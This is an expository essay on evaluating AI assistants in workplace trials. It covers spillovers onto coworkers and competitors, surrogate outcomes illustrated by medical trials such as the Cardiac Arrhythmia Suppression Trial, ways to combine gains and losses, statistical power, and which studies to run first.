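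These two findings don't have equally good comparison groups. Cui and colleagues estimated the gain in callbacks by comparing people with and without access to the tool. But both groups competed in the same market, where people with access submitted 85% of applications, so the comparison can't show how either group would have done if the tool had never existed. The fall in the letters' value comes from comparing the whole market before and after the tool's release. Part of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five weeks before the tool.

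The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work did not noticeably change, and neither did pay. If employers interview the same number of people as before, an extra callback for one applicant means one fewer for someone else, as in the French study. But applicants did save time, submitting more than three-quarters of the letters written with the tool within a minute. If the same jobs get done for the same pay and thousands of people spend less time on applications, the net effect could be positive even though applicants' average chances don't improve. The study did not measure how much time applicants saved or how much time employers spent finding other ways to choose among them.

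### Trials that randomize teams

Few trials of AI have randomized groups of any kind. Only one of the 17 randomized programming studies in the review mentioned earlier did. The best-known trial with teams is probably *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua and co-authors. In it, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it.

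That trial can show how AI changes the value of having a teammate. It can't show what happens to someone whose teammate has AI when she doesn't, because either both members of a pair had AI or neither did. The pairs also worked on a single task, so nobody had to deal with the results afterward.

No published trial of an AI assistant appears to have randomly varied what share of each team got the assistant and then randomly chosen which members got it. Such two-stage trials are uncommon even for vaccines. The paper *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes them as rarely conducted or justified.

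Researchers could look for effects on coworkers in trials that have already taken place. When a company randomly gives licences to half of its volunteers, as in the Microsoft Copilot trial, some teams get more licences than others by chance. Keen teams also get more because they have more volunteers, so researchers would need to compare each team's licences with the number expected from its volunteers. A team with eight volunteers should get four licences on average, and a team with two should get one. If the first gets five and the second gets none, the first is one above its expected number and the second is one below, and both differences are due to chance. If people without licences do worse in teams that got more than expected, their coworkers' use of the assistant is probably harming them.

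A new trial could look for spillovers more directly. A company with 100 teams might give a new coding agent to half of the programmers in 55 teams and to no one in the other 45. Teams that share reviewers should count as one group. The company should record finished work and hours for everyone, including reviewers, managers and people who declined to take part. It should also record how much AI the 45 comparison teams already use.

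A trial within one company still can't measure effects on its competitors. If a design agency with AI wins three extra contracts that would have gone to rival agencies, its trial will correctly show a gain of three, although clients are buying no more design work than before. An online marketplace can measure this better by randomizing whole categories of work. Freelancer.com, for example, could have offered its letter-writing tool to nobody in some job categories, half of the applicants in others and everyone in the rest, then compared hiring, pay and time spent across categories. Because some people apply in several categories, it would have to group categories that share many applicants.

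## Adding gains and losses into one result

Researchers who measure hiring, pay and time spent still have to combine the results to judge the overall effect. Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment prevents one disease and causes another. Their simplest solution is to count deaths from all causes, since a patient doesn't benefit if screening saves her from cancer but the surgery that follows kills her. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* argues that patients care about dying from any cause, not just from cancer.

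Counting every death also avoids disputes about causes. Doctors may not connect a death from cancer treatment with the screening that led to it, which makes screening look better than it is. They may also blame a death on cancer just because screening had found a tumor, which makes screening look worse. Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019), in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, describe both biases and estimate how large a trial must be to avoid them. Even the most common cancers each cause only 3 to 4% of deaths, so cutting deaths from one of them by 20% would reduce all deaths by at most 0.8%. In their simulations, detecting an effect on all deaths required about 40,000 heavy smokers in each group for lung cancer screening and 600,000 people in each group for colorectal screening.

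### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress these beats to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. By March 1989 its researchers had recruited 2,309 patients, and the drugs had suppressed irregular beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them a drug or a placebo. In *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers announced that they had stopped testing two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of 10 months, 7.7% of the patients assigned to these drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those assigned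 to a placebo.

*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final figures for the two drugs.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs had worked as intended on the heartbeat of every patient in this table, but they more than doubled the death rate. Counting only deaths from arrhythmia would have revealed the danger but missed about a third of the extra deaths from heart problems. Looking for milder side effects would not have revealed it, because fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

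### When a quick outcome can replace a slow one

In this case, doctors had relied on a surrogate outcome, a quickly measured outcome used in place of the slower one that matters. DeMets and colleagues give two conditions for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome that matters, and the treatment's effect on it must fully capture the treatment's net effect on that outcome. Irregular heartbeats met only the first condition, because the drugs also harmed patients in some way that the drop in irregular beats did not reflect.

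Anyone who judges an assistant's net effect from a single-task trial is using performance on that task as a surrogate for the net effect. That would have been a mistake in the Turkish mathematics trial, where ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores but lowered exam scores.

To check the second condition, researchers need several trials that measured both outcomes. DeMets and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. Patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, but across the trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57. A surrogate that works for one class of drugs may also fail for another. Similarly, even if trials showed that faster writing with a chatbot predicts a more productive year, the same might not be true for AI agents.

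### Predicting long-run effects from early ones

Economists often want to know how a programme will affect people years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction. They first use a separate dataset, which records both early and long-run outcomes, to learn how well each early outcome predicts the long-run one. They then apply that formula to everyone in the trial and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups. In the simplest version, the predicted long-run effect is

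γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + …

where each τ is the treatment's effect on one early outcome and each γ is the weight of that outcome in the prediction.

Suppose a month-long trial finds that an assistant raises output by 8 units per week and lowers scores on an unassisted test by 3 points. In the company's older records, each extra weekly unit of output in someone's first month predicts 0.5 more units per week a year later, and each extra test point predicts 1 more. The index predicts a long-run gain of 0.5 × 8 − 1 × 3 = 1 unit per week.

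This prediction is unbiased under three assumptions. The trial must have assigned the treatment at random, or as good as at random after adjusting for people's backgrounds. The treatment must affect the long-run outcome only through the early ones, so that similar people with the same early results have the same expected long-run outcome whether or not they were treated. And the early outcomes must predict the long-run outcome equally well in both datasets.

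Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for Californian welfare recipients. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them using records from three other sites.

| Effect on employment in Riverside | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual average over nine years | 6.4 |
| Average over the first 18 months | 11.7 |
| Index based on the first 18 months | 6.1 |

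The programme's effect faded, so the early average was almost twice the true figure, while the index was close to it. But an index based on only the first three months would have predicted 1.1 points, and nobody could have known in advance that 18 months would be enough. The 18-month data also failed a test of the third assumption, although the discrepancy was small. Without the second assumption, the same data would have been consistent with anything from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain.

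AI makes these assumptions harder to defend. In the company's older records, people who produced a lot in their first month were probably skilled. With an assistant, people can produce a lot without being skilled, so their output predicts less reliably how they will do later. Including the unassisted test helps, but only if it covers the skills that matter.

An assistant continues to affect people who keep using it after the trial. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out that a permanent change of this kind violates the usual assumptions about surrogates. They report that 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities agreed at a workshop that researchers can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments.

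### Four ways to combine outcomes

Most effects of an assistant can't be added up in a single natural unit, as deaths can, so someone has to choose how much weight each effect gets in the total. Suppose an hour is worth $50, and a trial finds that an assistant saves people an average of 3 hours a month, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. But 14% of people with the assistant make a serious mistake that month, compared with 10% of controls. Whether the assistant helps on net depends on how the company combines these results.

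| Method | Result | Adopt the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Money, if a mistake costs $2,500 | Gain of $50 per person | Yes |
| Money, if a mistake costs $5,000 | Loss of $50 per person | No |
| Equal weights, with both outcomes in standard deviations | Gain of 0.31 | Yes |
| Win ratio, with mistakes ranked first | 1.76 wins per loss | Yes |
| Time saved, if mistakes rise by no more than 2 points | Limit exceeded | No |

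Converting gains and losses to money makes the trade-off explicit. The time saved is worth $150 per person and the assistant causes 4 extra mistakes per 100 people, so the gains outweigh the losses only if the average mistake costs less than $3,750. Reporting this break-even figure lets readers apply their own estimate of what a mistake costs. The method works less well for outcomes without an obvious price, such as loneliness or a lost skill.

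Researchers can instead fix weights in advance, which prevents them from choosing weights that favour the result they want. With equal weights, the average here favours the assistant however serious a mistake is, because the assistant improves time by 0.75 standard deviations and worsens mistakes by only 0.13. The standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people, not how much it matters.

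People often can't agree on how much weight to give each outcome. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for using the win ratio, which only requires people to rank the outcomes. Researchers compare every treated person with every control on the most important outcome, and move on to the next outcome only if the two tie. The win ratio is the number of pairs in which the treated person does better, divided by the number in which the control does better.

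In the example, the treated person wins on mistakes in 8.6% of pairs and loses in 12.6%. The other 78.8% are ties, which the researchers decide by time saved. If mistakes and speed are unrelated, the treated person wins about 70% of those ties, and so almost 64% of all pairs. Ranking mistakes first made little difference because most people made none. The method also counts winning by five minutes as much as avoiding a disaster.

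Something similar happened in a trial of a device that repairs a leaking heart valve. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) lists the trial's wins and losses at each rank.

| Outcome, most important first | Wins for the device | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 |
| Hospitalization for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 |
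| Large improvement in quality of life | 6,516 | 2,128 |
| Total | 11,348 | 7,643 |

The win ratio was 1.48, a statistically significant benefit. Without the last outcome, the device would have had 4,832 wins and 5,515 losses, for a ratio of 0.88. That ratio could easily be due to chance, but it would not have shown a benefit. Patients knew whether they had received the device, and Ajufo and colleagues suspect that a placebo effect explains much of the improvement in reported quality of life. Trials of AI assistants have the same weakness whenever they ask people how they feel, because participants know whether they have the assistant.

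The ratio also ignores ties, which made up 38% of the pairs. Ajufo and colleagues would count half of the ties as wins and half as losses, which lowers the ratio to 1.28. Pocock and colleagues prefer to also report the difference between the percentages of wins and losses, which is 12 percentage points here.

The fourth method chooses one main outcome and sets limits on how much harm is acceptable elsewhere. It suits harms that no saving could justify, such as a leak of patients' records. The whole confidence interval has to fall within the limit, as it does for a claim that an assistant has no effect on skill. Even if the assistant caused no extra mistakes, a trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point rise in mistakes.

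For most workplace trials, it seems best to report every outcome separately, then give a total in money with its break-even values, and to set strict limits on only a few serious harms. Researchers should make these choices before they see the results.

### Why small trials miss losses that matter

An assistant may produce a large gain in a small part of someone's work and a small loss across the rest. Suppose one task takes up 10% of a woman's week and an assistant helps her get 30% more done on it. That adds 3% to the value of her week. If she gets 3.3% less done in the other 90%, the loss cancels the gain.

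The gain is far easier to detect than the loss. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, where *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation. If output varies between people by 30% of the average in both kinds of work:

| Effect | *d* | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% gain on the task | 1 | 16 |
| 3.3% loss on everything else | 0.11 | 1,270 |

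Detecting the loss takes about 80 times as many people as detecting the benefit. It would take 9 times as many if the task filled a quarter of the week, and the same number if it filled half. Trials of tasks that fill little of the week are therefore the least likely to detect a loss that would cancel the benefit.

With 16 people in each group, researchers would have only about a 6% chance of finding the 3.3% loss statistically significant, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no effect. Even if they measured no change in the other work, the confidence interval would run from a 21% loss to a 21% gain. Adding up the whole week would give a net effect between −16% and +22%. A paper could truthfully report a large gain on the task and no significant harm elsewhere, and a reader would still have almost no idea whether the assistant helped overall.

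If people's output before the trial has a correlation of 0.8 with their output during it, adjusting for the earlier output would reduce the number of people needed from 1,270 to about 460.

Very large studies can rule out even small harms. *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lei, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combined 17 trials of cancer screening with 1.3 million participants. It looked separately at deaths from causes other than the cancer each trial screened for, instead of adding up all deaths. The estimated effect of screening on these deaths was +0.2%, with a confidence interval from −0.5% to +0.9%.

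In the lung screening trials, lung cancer caused 25.6% of deaths among controls, so preventing a fifth of those would reduce all deaths by 5.1%. Even the upper limit, a 0.9% rise in other deaths, could not cancel this. In the colorectal trials, the same calculation gives a reduction of only 0.7%, which a 0.9% rise could cancel. Better evidence for colorectal cancer comes from four trials of one screening method, sigmoidoscopy. Heijnsdijk and colleagues report that these trials together found a statistically significant 2.5% fall in deaths from all causes.

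Lei and colleagues recommend measuring the intended and unintended effects separately before combining them. This works well for AI too, because a single total would not show that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the work outside the task.

### The case for single-task trials

Whole-person trials are slow and expensive, and companies release new AI models every few months. A single-task trial can give a precise answer in a week with a few dozen people, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model appears. By the time a two-year study ends, its participants may have stopped using the assistant it tested.

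Longer trials also have to deal with model updates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, since an update during the trial changes the treatment. But after a year, a fixed model is out of date. If researchers allow updates, they measure the effect of a particular series of models. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of these updates as an unsolved problem in long experiments.

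There is also good evidence that short experiments usually get the direction of an effect right. Most of the experts at the workshop thought that effects rarely switch between positive and negative over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments at Netflix and found that predictions from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the results at 63 days about 95% of the time. But the predictions missed 21 to 35% of the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days.

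This evidence supports keeping trials short more than it supports limiting them to one task. The platforms mostly compared early and late measurements of similar outcomes, such as how often people used the service. They did not test whether an improvement in one activity predicts changes in the person's other activities. A trial can be short and still cover those activities, for example by recording all of someone's work for two weeks.

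In some cases, a change's long-term effect is the opposite of its short-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook turned off some of its filters for low-quality posts, including clickbait. After a month, the affected users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. The experts thought such reversals were more likely when a change affected the quality of content. An assistant that gives students finished answers could plausibly improve their work this month and worsen it next year, while one that makes them think could do the opposite.

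Single-task trials are most useful for choosing between two assistants that people would use in the same way, because any spillovers are probably similar and mostly cancel out in the comparison. They may also be enough for short, self-contained jobs that people do alone and don't need to learn from. They are much less useful for deciding whether a whole company should start using AI agents.

### Which studies to run first

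A single-task trial is a sensible first step because it can rule out many tools with little work. It should record effort as well as time and quality, since a tool can free an expert's attention without improving their results. If the tool improves none of these, there is usually little reason to continue testing it.

Next, researchers can run separate experiments on the spillovers that seem most likely. A dual-task trial makes sense if people will supervise agents while doing other work, while a test of unassisted performance matters more if they are supposed to be learning. These experiments can use paid volunteers instead of a company's own staff, and they show which effects are large enough to measure at work.

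A whole-person trial should come third. It would randomly assign people or teams and record everyone's finished work and hours for several weeks or more. Few employers have the thousand or more people per group needed to detect a small loss, so most would have to pool their results, as the 66 firms in the Microsoft Copilot trial did.

Finally, researchers could have a small group wait much longer to get the assistant, to check whether the early results predicted the later ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms learn a great deal from even a few long experiments.

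Researchers don't need to repeat every step for each new model. A quick trial may be enough if people use the new model much as they used the old one. But if the new model changes how they work, for example by letting them run several agents at once, the earlier estimates of spillovers may no longer apply.

### Questions to ask about a published evaluation

- What did the researchers assign at random, and could the assistant have affected the tasks, weeks or people they used for comparison?
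- Did the control group have no AI, an older model or whatever they normally use, and how do the researchers know?
- How many people or tasks dropped out after random assignment, and did more drop out of one group?
- Which version of the assistant did people use, and did it change during the trial?
- What share of people's work did the researchers measure, and did they include the time of colleagues who checked or used the results?
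- Did they look for unintended gains as well as losses?
- If they found no significant harm, how large a loss does the confidence interval allow, and would it cancel the gain?
- If they used a quick outcome in place of a slow one, has any trial of a similar tool measured both?
- If they combined several outcomes, when did they choose the weights, and what weights would reverse the verdict?
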